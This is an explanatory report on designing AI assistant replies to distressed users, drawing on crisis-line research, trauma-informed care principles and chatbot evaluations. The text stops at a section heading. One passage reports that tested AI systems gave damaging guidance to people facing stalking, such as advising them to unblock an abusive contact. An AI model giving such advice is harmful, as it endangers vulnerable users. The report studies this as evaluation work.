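# Designing AI assistant responses to distressed users: evidence from trauma-informed care and crisis lines

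## What the terms mean and why crisis lines are a source of evidence

General-purpose AI assistants are programs that answer requests on almost any subject in ordinary language. People use them for homework, code and recipes, and people in emotional distress use them too. Someone who came for help with a cover letter may write, a few messages in, that they can't go on. The assistant will reply within seconds. It could ask whether the person is thinking about suicide, give a helpline number, ask what has happened, or carry on with the letter. This report is about what the assistant should say in such cases and who decides.

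The company that develops an AI assistant decides beforehand how it should respond to distressed users, partly through training and partly in a model specification, a written account of how the model should behave. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec. The people who write these documents can draw on long experience of human care, including trauma-informed care and crisis lines. Trauma-informed care is a way of running any service, from a clinic to a housing office, on the assumption that some of its users have lived through trauma. It is not a treatment for trauma. Crisis lines offer immediate support by telephone, text or chat to people in distress. Their situation is the closest to the assistant's, because responders have to answer people they don't know, often in writing.

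### How many people this concerns

The most direct figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time. 0.15% of that total is 1.2 million people a week, the number that Bentley and colleagues (2026) use in *JMIR AI*.

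ChatGPT has grown since then. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of the share in crisis. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion. If the share is still 0.15%, a billion users would include 1.5 million people in crisis each week. That assumption is very uncertain, since OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users changed.

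Rare events are also hard to count. Take a million users, of whom 1,500 really are expressing suicidal intent, and a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everybody else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so a raw count would put the share at 0.23% instead of 0.15%. Cut the false alarms to one in ten thousand and the raw count drops below 0.15%. (These error rates are invented; OpenAI describes the problem but gives no rates for its own detector.)

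Distressed use includes much more than suicidal intent. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI, and almost half of those with severe psychological distress, had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports ranging from 3% to 70% of AI users and settled on roughly 27%, but stressed that the underlying studies lack a common definition. The choice of definition can change the estimate greatly. epocrates, a medical reference service, described an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations in which 4.90% counted as mental health use if they only had to contain mental health content, but 0.21% did if a real, identifiable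 person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem. These are shares of conversations rather than users, so they don't contradict the survey figures, since someone who confides in an assistant once may use it many times for other things.

### What a crisis line does

The best-documented service is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a national US line staffed by local centers. It began using that number in July 2022. *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* (Shields, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had received 17.7 million contacts since then. Under the 988 Lifeline's standards (2025), people can get help without giving their name, age or any other identifying information.

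988 Lifeline tells people who use its chat service that the counselor will ask about their safety, feelings and social situation, and whether they have thoughts of suicide, and will make a safety plan with them if necessary. A counselor who thinks the person is in danger will talk about emergency services or ask for contact details, so the chat may not stay fully anonymous. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* summarizes the World Health Organization's guidance that crisis lines should relieve distress and make practical steps toward safety and further care possible.

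In this report, distress covers fear, grief, hopelessness or a sense of being overwhelmed, whether or not the person is in danger. For a crisis, Shields and colleagues quote the definition used by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. Something has disrupted the person's thoughts, emotions, behavior or functioning, and they need assessment and treatment soon, before the condition worsens or becomes dangerous. Many people who contact a crisis line are not in crisis in this sense. One Missouri counselor described regular callers who mostly had no suicidal thoughts and treated the staff almost as friends to keep up to date.

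Active listening means reflecting, restating and accepting what a person says without steering them. In collaborative problem-solving, the counselor gathers facts about the person's problem and works out with them what to do next. Most conversations can include both, and much of the research on crisis lines concerns the balance between them.

Risk assessment means asking directly about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and past attempts. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* organize the assessment under four headings from the national network: desire, intent, capability and buffers (whatever holds the person back). Staff there try to work with the person on staying safe before they consider more forceful intervention.

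A safety plan is a short personal list that the counselor and the person draw up together. The standard version, as Shields and colleagues set it out, has six parts:

1. warning signs that suicidal thoughts are likely to come
2. things the person can do alone to cope
3. people or places that offer distraction
4. people who can give real help
5. emergency resources
6. steps that make the home safer

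Most of the evidence for safety plans comes from settings where the clinician and patient already know each other. Shields and colleagues found little evidence from crisis lines, where the counselor and caller may have fifteen minutes and will probably never speak again.

An assistant has the same limitation and others. People who call a crisis line know what they have reached, and the trained person who answers can send help. The person with the cover letter did not ask for any of this. Findings from crisis lines therefore apply best to assistants when they concern what a few sentences from a stranger can do, and less well when they depend on what a counselor can arrange.

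### Three meanings of "scripted"

Critics of crisis lines and of AI assistants both complain about "scripted" responses, but the word can mean three things. A service can fix the exact wording. It can require a step, such as asking about suicide, and leave the wording to the counselor. Or it can fix the order, so that certain questions come before any advice. A response is scripted to the extent that the service sets any of these in advance, regardless of what the person says, and adaptive to the extent that its content, order or tone depends on what the person has said.

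Most real replies are partly scripted and partly improvised. Suppose a developer requires the assistant to ask "Are you having thoughts of suicide?", in those exact words, whenever a message hints at suicide. A user writes that her partner has moved out, that she hasn't slept for three nights and that she can't do this anymore. The assistant replies that three nights without sleep would wear anyone down, and that the flat must feel very quiet. Then it asks the required question. She says no, she meant she can't face her job in this state, and the assistant turns to what she might tell her manager in the morning.

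Here the developer scripted the question and its wording. The assistant based its opening sentences on the user's message, along with everything it said after her answer. If the developer had also fixed the order and put the question first, the user would have seen it before the assistant responded to the rest of her message. A counselor can also do the reverse, working through all six parts of a safety plan in strict order without using any scripted sentences.

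Crisis lines mix them as well. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation and supplies a question that begins "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days". The contents of the supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, divide the assessment that follows into essential elements and situation-specific ones.

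The three kinds of fixing guard against different mistakes. Set wording helps a nervous counselor who might otherwise ask in a way that invites a "no", and a required step helps one who would rather not ask at all. Their drawbacks also differ and depend on the person. A Missouri counselor told Shields and colleagues that some callers grow nervous when the conversation turns to a structured plan, especially its emergency section, because they hear "emergency" and think of hospital. Another called the plan's structure "good as a guide, but you can't just stick to it". This evidence comes from the impressions of 28 staff members who agreed to be interviewed, so it shows how counselors handle a fixed structure but not whether callers do better when counselors depart from it.

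### Why outcomes are hard to study

Finding that out would take outcome research, and that evidence is weaker than the age of these services might suggest. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and rated 80% of the evidence at high risk of bias. Only two of the studies were randomized trials, and one of those enrolled worried relatives and friends of suicidal men rather than people in crisis. A newer review of 24 studies, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging, finding that distress and suicidal thoughts fell after telephone and text contacts. But most of that evidence concerns short-term outcomes, meaning changes in mood, distress or suicidal urgency during or soon after the contact.

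Anonymity limits what researchers can learn about callers. *Predictors of Suicide Ideation and Attempt Planning in a Large Sample* examined 32,889 counseling calls to New Zealand's Lifeline but had no record of any caller's age, gender or ethnicity, because the service did not collect information that might identify people. Anonymity also makes it harder to follow up with callers. In one Quebec study that Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed, follow-up data a week later covered 8.7% of the original sample. Asking for personal details can drive people away. Spahn and colleagues describe a Canadian prevention website where many visitors left when they were asked for them.

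Most studies also lack a comparison group, because no service will turn away suicidal callers at random to see how they fare. Instead, they compare the same callers at the beginning and end of a call. But people tend to reach out when they feel worst, so some of them would have felt better an hour later even without the call.

Many studies also use silent monitors, who listen to calls without the caller's knowledge and rate the caller's state at the start and end. Trained monitors can agree closely with one another, but they also hear the counselor, and a monitor who admires the counselor's warm manner may rate the caller as calmer. Asking callers directly introduces a different bias, because callers choose whether to answer. At Crisis Text Line, a text-based counseling service in the United States, only 29% of conversations receive a rating, and 87% of those ratings are positive.

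Confounding is the most serious difficulty in working out what to say to a distressed person. It occurs when a third factor affects both the counselor's behavior and the outcome. In crisis work, that factor is usually how badly off the caller is. Hoffberg and colleagues report that in Hong Kong, older men who had used a helpline died by suicide at a rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. People at higher risk are more likely to call, so the higher rate is not evidence that the helpline did harm.

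The same thing happens inside a service, where it is harder to spot. Suppose a service takes 100 mild calls and 100 severe ones, and counselors ask detailed risk questions in 20 of the mild calls and 80 of the severe ones. The questions have no effect, so 80% of mild callers and 40% of severe callers end the call calmer whether or not they are asked. Among the 100 calls with risk questions, 48 callers end calmer. Among the 100 without, 72 do. A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that risk questions do harm, but the groups differ only because counselors asked the questions more often in severe calls.

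Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, worked through this problem with records from Crisis Text Line. For two counselors, J and K, the difference in average outcomes breaks into two parts:

observed difference = (how J's texters fared with J − how they would have fared with K) + (how J's texters would have fared with K − how K's texters fared with K)

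Only the part in the first pair of brackets is about the counselors, and the rest is a difference between the texters. Counselors also react to the person they are talking to, which further complicates the comparison. For example, they say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, but that doesn't mean they should say it more often.

Zhang and colleagues studied 4,861 counselors with at least 80 conversations each. They measured each counselor's habits in half of those conversations and the outcomes in the other half, so that a texter who was easy to help could not affect both measurements. They then compared counselors only within the same shift, where the platform assigns texters at random. In the raw data, counselors wrote more positively in conversations that texters rated well. Most of that link disappeared after these corrections because it had largely reflected texters who were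 easier to help. A habit of writing longer messages, or of echoing the texter's own language, remained a better predictor of good ratings. But a model that used such habits to predict which of two counselors would get better ratings was right only 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even the corrected result only estimates what would happen if the service gave more conversations to counselors who already have a certain habit. It doesn't estimate the effect of telling every counselor to adopt that habit, which is the kind of instruction a developer writes in a model specification. Counselors who write at length may also be more patient, for example, and telling others to write at length wouldn't make them more patient.

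### How developers test a reply

Developers can get around part of this problem with an evaluation, a repeatable test of a model's behavior, usually on written or simulated conversations. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring each response. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a response meets a criterion. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), for example, pairs mental health conversations with physician-written rubrics and uses models from more than one company as judges.

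In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that studies the behavior of AI models, published an evaluation in which 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems. Automated judges scored the systems on 14 behaviors. Caller severity doesn't confound the comparison because every system can be tested with the same simulated user, whereas a crisis line can't replay a call. But a simulated user has no distress to relieve, so the scores measure whether a reply has the features that experts want, and experts differ. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses were desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

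## Trauma-informed care: its principles and the evidence for it

Experts who disagree about a reply might agree more often if they shared an account of good care, and trauma-informed care is an obvious candidate. Much of the research on it uses the definition in guidance from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2014).

The guidance grew partly out of patients' complaints. At a 1994 SAMHSA conference, women who had survived trauma described how standard hospital practices had re-traumatized them, often by bringing back memories of earlier abuse. SAMHSA developed the 2014 text through consensus among survivors, practitioners, researchers and policymakers, rather than from a trial. It also put a draft online, where just over 2,000 people left some 20,000 comments or endorsements of other people's comments.

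SAMHSA defines trauma as resulting from an event or set of circumstances that a person experiences as harmful or life-threatening and that has lasting adverse effects on their functioning or well-being. Two siblings removed from the same abusive home may experience the removal differently. The effects can also start late, and the person may not connect them with the event. So neither a caseworker nor an assistant can infer trauma from an event that someone mentions, or rule it out because nobody has mentioned one.

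SAMHSA bases trauma-informed care on four assumptions, which it calls the four R's. Everyone in the organization *realizes* how widespread trauma is, *recognizes* its signs, *responds* by building that knowledge into policies and practices, and *resists* re-traumatization. SAMHSA also recommends "universal precautions", a term from infection control, meaning that staff expect trauma among the people they serve and take care with all of them. This suits an AI assistant, which usually has no information about the user's past. It can ask permission before any painful question without first working out whether the user has a history of abuse.

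Advocates often describe the change as a move from "What is wrong with you?" to "What happened to you?", as *Which Theoretical Models or Frameworks Are Used to Understand Trauma‐Informed Care* recounts. The second question is meant to guide how staff understand behavior. A stranger who opens with it could retraumatize the person, which the fourth assumption warns against.

### The six principles in a service and in a chat

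SAMHSA wrote for organizations with staff and premises, so applying its principles to a text conversation takes some interpretation. Suppose a user asks for help writing an email to her landlord requesting a change of locks. She adds that her ex-husband keeps turning up at the door and that she hasn't slept.

Safety, the first principle, is both physical and psychological, and SAMHSA gives high priority to what the people served regard as safe. A ward nurse who follows this principle will hesitate to restrain a patient with a history of sexual abuse, because restraint may repeat part of that experience. In the chat, the assistant can help with the email and then ask, "Is it all right if I ask about your ex-husband? You don't have to answer." The assistant should also take seriously what she considers dangerous, since advice that suits most tenants may not be safe for her.

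Under the principle of trustworthiness and transparency, staff tell people the rules and what will happen next, keeping in mind that frightened people may struggle to take in information. A receptionist might explain who will read an intake form before handing it over. Before the user discloses more, the assistant can explain in two short sentences that it is a program, that it can't call anyone for the user and, if this is true, that company staff may review the conversation.

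Peer support comes from people who have lived through trauma. A service can hire them or introduce clients to them. An AI assistant has no such past, so it can't truthfully tell a user that it knows from experience how they feel. It can suggest a survivors' group or help the user write to a friend who has been through something similar.

Collaboration and mutuality means reducing the difference in power between staff and clients. For example, a caseworker draws up a plan with the client instead of presenting a finished one. SAMHSA includes clerical and housekeeping staff in this principle, quoting an expert's remark that "one does not have to be a therapist to be therapeutic." The assistant could ask the user what she has already tried and invite her to correct its draft.

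The principle of empowerment, voice and choice overlaps with collaboration. Staff build on people's strengths and let them make their own decisions. One of SAMHSA's examples is a gynecology clinic that explains an invasive procedure step by step. In the chat, the assistant might set out a few options and what each could lead to, and accept it if she only wants the email.

The last principle covers cultural, historical and gender issues. Staff set aside stereotypes, offer services that fit people's gender and culture, and acknowledge harm that whole communities have suffered, such as forced relocation. Likewise, the assistant shouldn't assume that a user's family will take her side or that she would feel safe calling the police. It can ask whom she trusts.

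These principles can conflict, and SAMHSA doesn't rank them. If a user doesn't want to discuss how she is coping, respect for her choice favors dropping the subject. But a crisis line that requires counselors to ask about suicide in every conversation will ask anyway. The counselor can't honestly tell her that she can avoid the question, but can tell her that she doesn't have to answer it.

Much of the framework also can't be seen in any single reply. SAMHSA lists ten areas for an organization to change, including governance, staff training and financing. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that applies this approach to AI. The toolkit prompts a service to consider, for example, whether users helped design the system and can opt out of it.

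### Whether it improves outcomes

The evidence depends heavily on what researchers count as trauma-informed care. *Trauma informed interventions* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 studies of adults, 19 of them randomized trials. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder improved significantly in 11 of the 23 studies that targeted them, depression in 9 of 16 and anxiety in 5 of 10. The studies averaged 78 participants, so some may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

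The bigger difficulty is that many of those studies tested specific treatments. Han and colleagues also searched for "trauma-focused", a term that usually refers to treatment. The interventions they found most often were cognitive behavioral therapy and eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, in which a patient recalls a distressing memory while following a moving stimulus. One study tested treatment for phantom limb pain in ten people, and another tested treatment for dental phobia. These results are weak evidence about a service that simply takes more care with everyone.

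Maynard, Farina and colleagues (2019) distinguished treatment from service-wide care in *Effects of trauma‐informed approaches in schools*. To qualify for their review, a study needed a comparison group and a program with at least two of three elements: staff training, trauma-focused services, and changes to the school's environment and practices. They began with 9,102 references and read 67 studies in full. None qualified, and 49 were excluded because they were neither randomized nor quasi-experimental. At least 17 US states had therefore introduced the approach in schools without good evidence of an effect, though the lack of qualifying studies doesn't show that the approach fails.

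That search ended in 2017, and research on schools has grown since. Switchboard's *Do trauma-informed school practices lead to improved mental health and academic outcomes* (2025) covered 15 systematic reviews, 11 of which found positive outcomes such as reduced trauma symptoms and better behavior. Switchboard called the evidence strong but acknowledged that many of the studies used designs that produce moderate or suggestive evidence. Reviews of one field also tend to include the same studies, so the 11 favorable reviews are not independent of one another. The Community Guide's *Multi-Tiered Trauma-Informed School Programs to Improve Mental Health Among Youth*, however, concluded that more studies are needed to determine whether such programs work.

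*Effectiveness of Trauma-Informed Care Programs* (2025) reports the most favorable figure, an effect of d = 0.72 pooled from 13 randomized trials in various service systems. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.72 puts the average participant ahead of about 76% of the comparison group. This is a sizable benefit, and the estimate deserves more weight than a count of favorable reviews because it comes from randomized trials.

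Developers still can't learn from this evidence whether asking permission before a painful question helped anyone, because a program usually changes several things at once. In *Trauma-Informed Care on mental health wards*, Nikopaschos, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report that self-harm and the use of restrictive practices fell significantly after a project on acute wards of Britain's National Health Service. The project combined staff training, resources to help patients steady themselves, and team discussions built around a framework for understanding each patient's distress. Any of these could have caused the improvement. *Integrating trauma-informed principles into collaborative care for depression in primary care* acknowledges the same problem. Nobody has yet shown that the trauma-informed components add anything to ordinary collaborative care, and the available trial tested them together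 with other components.

The effects of training are clearer for staff than for clients. *The Outcomes of Trauma-Informed Practice in Youth Justice* summarizes a review by Purtle, who found that training improved staff members' knowledge, attitudes and behavior. It was unclear how long the gains lasted or whether clients benefited. A developer could easily leave the same gap in the evidence by showing that an assistant writes in a more trauma-informed way without checking whether users fare better.

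### Are the principles too vague to test?

Besides the shortage of trials, Maynard and colleagues objected that researchers had not agreed on what is essential to a trauma-informed approach and used several overlapping names for it. It was unclear what schools were doing when they claimed to follow the approach, and Maynard and colleagues suspected that practice varied widely between schools. If so, a good result in one district is a poor guide to results in another, and supporters can always blame a bad result on poor implementation.

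The definition of trauma-informed care was still in question eleven years after SAMHSA's guidance. *Trauma informed care* (Nguyen-Feng, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to the editorial *Trauma-Informed Care*, the reviewers' task included examining how the field defines the approach and its components.

SAMHSA's guidance is deliberately general. It offers principles "rather than a prescribed set of practices or procedures", since a juvenile prison and a maternity clinic can't follow the same procedure. Each organization works through sample questions, such as how staff keep people informed of rules and schedules, and writes its own policies. SAMHSA wants the trauma-informed approach "hard-wired" into those policies so that it doesn't depend on a training workshop or one well-meaning manager.

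This is a reasonable defense of breadth, but it leaves the testing to whoever writes the procedure. A clinic can test its own intake routine, and a good result is evidence for that routine. Similarly, somebody has to decide what "trustworthy" requires of an assistant before anyone can test for it. One testable requirement is that the assistant tells users, before they disclose something, that it can't send help. A developer who turns the principles into specification clauses would have to choose such requirements first.

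### What chatbot designers have made of the principles

*Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026) is the fullest survey of chatbots, covering 38 publications about 28 mental health chatbots. None of the publications cited SAMHSA's framework, so the reviewers looked for its principles first by name and then through any related idea.

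| Principle | Publications that name it, at least in part | Publications with a related idea |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 32 |
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 18 | 29 |
| Peer support | 1 | 3 |
| Collaboration and mutuality | 11 | 26 |
| Empowerment, voice and choice | 3 | 35 |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | 2 | 25 |

Peer support is almost absent, whether the count covers only explicit mentions or also includes related features. The count of 25 publications for cultural, historical and gender issues overstates how well they were covered, because 16 were included for accessibility, often only for questionnaire items about whether the chatbot was easy to use. None explicitly mentioned historical issues. Empowerment rises from 3 publications to 35 when features such as control over reminders are included, so the result depends greatly on how broadly the reviewers interpreted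 the principle. Explicit mentions can also be superficial. In 7 of the 11 publications that named collaboration, the word came from an item in a standard questionnaire about the bond between therapist and client.

The reviewers also collected design advice, some of it contradictory, such as letting users stay anonymous but addressing them by name, and making the chatbot human-like but plainly robotic. Some publications favored fixed, clinically checked content over AI-generated replies because it was safer, while users in others complained of repetition and wanted answers that fitted their situation. The review can't settle this choice between scripted and adaptive responses, because most of the chatbots followed fixed rules and only one was fully generative. The publications described crisis features for only half of the 28 chatbots, and only one study focused on patients with trauma.

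Lu, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *Trauma-Informed Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, surveyed 606 people and found that their answers grouped into five areas: trust and transparency, data safety, empowerment, peer support and cultural sensitivity. These are close to SAMHSA's list, although collaboration has no area of its own. Trust was the strongest predictor of whether people saw their chatbot as trauma-informed. But 92.9% of them did see it that way, so their answers to that question can hardly distinguish a good chatbot from a poor one.

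Chayn, a charity for survivors of gender-based violence, tried to be transparent about its chatbot, Little Window, by putting up notices that it was not a person, but many distressed users still thought it was. *Resisting Humanization* (Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen, 2026) recounts that Chayn launched the chatbot in 2017 to point people to answers on its website and took it offline in April 2020, after chat logs revealed the misunderstanding.

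Chayn's next AI tool, Survivor AI (2025), uses a language model to help people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent. It doesn't hold a conversation. It lays out its steps in advance, shows which ones use the language model, and lets users go at their own pace. Chayn also avoids presenting its AI as a friend or companion, because survivors may come to depend on it or trust it too much. Any warmth comes from other parts of the design, such as calming colors.

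Rossi and colleagues give no figures on how many users Little Window misled or whether Survivor AI serves people better. Jorgensen also worked with Chayn on its AI guidelines. Still, the logs are good evidence that an accurate notice can fail to inform users. A general-purpose assistant can't adopt Chayn's solution because its purpose is conversation. It may have to repeat that it is a program when a user seems to have forgotten, even if a notice on the screen already explains this.

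### Rating replies to people facing abuse

*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) examines technology-facilitated abuse, in which someone uses phones, accounts or tracking devices to stalk, threaten or control another person. The case of the user with the landlord resembles those in the paper. Ordinary security advice can backfire in such cases because changing a password may alert the abuser and resetting a phone may destroy evidence.

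Tabassum and colleagues drew 50 questions from posts in an online forum about stalking. In September 2025 they put each question to five systems in a fresh session, which produced 250 responses. Three were general-purpose models that have since been superseded (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and two were chatbots for survivors of domestic violence (HopeChat and Ruth). Two coders judged that 19.6% of the responses contained damaging guidance. For instance, Claude, GPT and Ruth recommended unblocking an abusive contact to recover messages, without addressing the risks of renewed contact.

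Three coders, two with backgrounds in social work and one in computer science, then rated how trauma-informed the responses were. The specialist chatbots did worst on empathy, with nearly 90% of Ruth's responses and about 80% of HopeChat's scoring 1 or 2 out of 5. Gemini did best on empathy, but only 38% of its responses scored 4 or 5, and it was weaker at considering risk and referring people to support. GPT led on voice and choice, with 59% of its responses scoring 4 or 5. HopeChat seemed to give less unsafe advice than some of the others partly because its advice was so general. A developer who measured only empathy, or only the absence of harm, would have ranked these systems quite differently.

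How far to trust such ratings depends on whether the coders agreed. Tabassum and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On a five-point scale, the version they used treats a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. Alpha was 0.63 for empathy, so the coders disagreed 37% as much as they would have by chance. For voice and choice it was 0.36, which means 64% as much. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended 0.80 as the standard and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Empathy falls just short of the minimum and voice and choice falls far short. (The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is a raw percentage, so it can't be set beside these figures.)

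Alpha can also be low because a feature is rare. For bias, which included stereotypes and victim-blaming, alpha was 0.30, but a second measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.96. Suppose two coders each flag three of 100 responses as biased, with only one in common. They agree on 96 responses, and AC1 is 0.96. Alpha is only about 0.32, because two coders who each flagged three responses at random would agree on about 94. AC1 is high because the coders agreed that most responses were not biased. For a developer looking for the few biased ones, it matters more that the coders agreed on only one of the five that either of them flagged.

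Rarity is a less likely explanation for voice and choice, because the scores varied widely. GPT's were mostly high, while 74% of Ruth's were 1 or 2. The definition is a more likely cause, because coders had to give one score for whether a response "presents safe options and preserves the victim's autonomy", even though these are separate questions. If a reply firmly tells a stalking victim to save the messages before blocking anyone, one coder may score it high for safety and another may score it low for giving orders. A list of eight options has the opposite problem, since it leaves the decision to her but may be too much for someone who is frightened.

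The coders agreed most on support information, with an alpha of 0.70. Its top label required a specific outside resource, which they could point to in the reply. Alpha was only 0.27 for risk-informed guidance (AC1 was 0.71), even though that was a yes-or-no choice and support information had three labels. For risk-informed guidance, coders had to decide which dangers a reply should have foreseen.

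The coders resolved their disagreements through discussion, which doesn't show that another team would have reached the same scores. Large gaps between systems, such as GPT's lead over Ruth on voice and choice, would probably remain if another team did the scoring, but a single response's score or a small difference between two versions of a model might not.

This was one rubric on one subject, so 0.36 doesn't prove that voice and choice can't be measured. A developer could split it into narrower questions, such as whether the reply offers more than one course of action, explains what each might lead to, and leaves the user free to decline. Coders would probably agree more on those. But even perfect agreement between coders wouldn't show that users who receive such replies are safer or calmer.

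## The Quebec study of directive and nondirective calls, 1997

Early researchers of crisis lines scored volunteers against a model of good psychotherapy and often found them lacking in empathy or too directive, but they rarely checked whether callers did better with the volunteers who scored well. Mishara and Daigle (1997), in *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*, checked this at two suicide prevention centers in Quebec. Brian Mishara, a psychologist, had volunteered with the Montreal center for over ten years, and people there were arguing about whether to teach volunteers a particular method.

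### Listening in on 617 calls

The Montreal center took about 52 calls a day and the one in Sherbrooke about eight. Volunteers had at least 32 hours of training, but the centers taught no particular style and gave no practice in active listening. The 263 callers in the study were all suicidal to some degree, and 71% reported a previous attempt.

Ethics committees allowed the researchers to listen to calls but not to record them, so five graduate students listened unnoticed and assigned each of the volunteer's responses to one of 20 categories as they heard it. They coded 66,953 responses by 110 volunteers. When two observers coded the same call, they agreed on 86% of responses (0.80 on kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does). In an average call, acceptance was the most common response, at 34%, followed by questions about the caller's situation at 26%. Information, suggestions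 and advice made up 15%.

The observers also rated, on a five-point scale, how depressed the caller sounded at the beginning and end of the call. The volunteers rated urgency, meaning the probability of a suicide attempt within two days, on a nine-point scale. The centers' records showed whether the caller had agreed to a contract, which combined a promise not to attempt suicide with follow-up steps toward solving the underlying problem.

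### How 20 categories became two styles

Mishara and Daigle didn't decide in advance which calls were directive. They turned each call into a profile of 20 percentages and used cluster analysis, a method of sorting items into groups whose members resemble one another. The program starts with a provisional average profile for each group and puts every call in the group whose average is nearer:

distance² = sum over the 20 categories of (call's percentage − group's average percentage)²

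The procedure then recalculates each group's averages and sorts the calls again, repeating until no call changes groups. In an invented example with only two categories, one group averages 45% acceptance and 20% questions, and the other averages 25% acceptance and 40% questions. A call with 40% acceptance and 30% questions has a squared distance of 125 from the first group and 325 from the second, so it joins the first.

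The program put 391 calls in one group and 226 in the other. In the larger group, volunteers used more acceptance, more approval and more unfinished sentences that the caller could complete ("You felt . . ."). Mishara and Daigle called this style "Rogerian" after Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centered therapy. Rogers believed that people could resolve their own difficulties if a therapist listened with acceptance and empathy and didn't steer them. In the smaller, "directive" group, volunteers asked more questions, gave more advice, talked more about themselves and were more often rejecting.

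The labels fit only loosely. Reflection, or saying back to people what they have expressed, is one of the techniques most closely associated with Rogers, but it was more common in the directive calls. The nondirective style in this study is therefore narrower than active listening. The result also doesn't prove that calls naturally come in two kinds, because this kind of program produces as many groups as the researcher requests.

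A directive response need not be scripted. A volunteer who asks "Is your sister home tonight?" because the caller has just mentioned a sister is being directive and adapting to the caller. An assistant that answers every disclosure with "That sounds really hard" is nondirective but scripted.

### What differed between the styles

| Outcome | Nondirective calls | Directive calls |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood fell | 16% | 10% |
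| Caller agreed to a contract | 72% | 61% |
| Caller hung up early | 11% | 20% |
| Urgency fell | 28% | 25% |

The differences in mood and contracts were statistically significant, but the difference in urgency was not. The mood effect was small. On the five-point scale, depression fell by an average of 0.20 points in nondirective calls and 0.08 in directive ones.

The rows on contracts and hang-ups partly measure the same thing, because a caller who has hung up can't agree to a contract. Among callers who stayed on the line, 81% agreed to one in nondirective calls and 76% in directive calls, a gap small enough to be chance. Callers who made a contract were also about equally likely to keep it, at 79% and 81%. (The paper's abstract implies that callers kept only 54% of contracts, but 54% is the share of all calls that led to a contract the caller kept.)

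The hang-ups are hard to interpret because calls tend to begin with questions. A caller who hangs up after three minutes has heard mostly questions, so the program is likely to class the call as directive even if the volunteer was about to stop asking and listen. Mishara and Daigle repeated the sorting without calls of a minute or less and got essentially the same two groups, but three-minute calls would still be in the data.

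### Regular callers and everyone else

The centers labeled people "chronic" callers if they phoned often over long periods with recurring problems. These people were 25% of the callers, but the paper's percentages imply that they made well over half of the calls.

To compare frequent callers with first-time and occasional callers, Mishara and Daigle divided all the calls into three equal groups by how much the volunteer used nondirective responses. Moderate or high use was associated with greater improvement in mood for both types of caller. High use was associated with a larger fall in urgency and with more contracts only among first-time and occasional callers.

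Mishara and Daigle suggest that a single conversation is unlikely to resolve a chronic caller's long-term difficulties. For contracts, the explanation may be that chronic callers agreed to them in 79% of calls, compared with 49% for other callers, so a better style had less room to raise the figure. Chronic callers may have agreed more often because they knew the routine.

Later research has not settled how to help people who call often. *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, by Mishara, Côté and Dargis, covers 27 studies. Nine of them didn't define a frequent caller, and another nine counted anyone who had called more than once. At one Australian service cited in the review, 3% of users made 60% of the calls. Frequent callers seem to be at least as suicidal as other callers, but the review found too little data to recommend any particular approach. LifeLine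 International's *Practice Guide on Frequent Caller Management* (2026) tells digital crisis services to assume that some people will contact them frequently. AI developers should probably assume the same, and an evaluation that uses only single conversations with new users would miss what happens to someone who comes back every night.

### Both styles worked inside a fixed procedure

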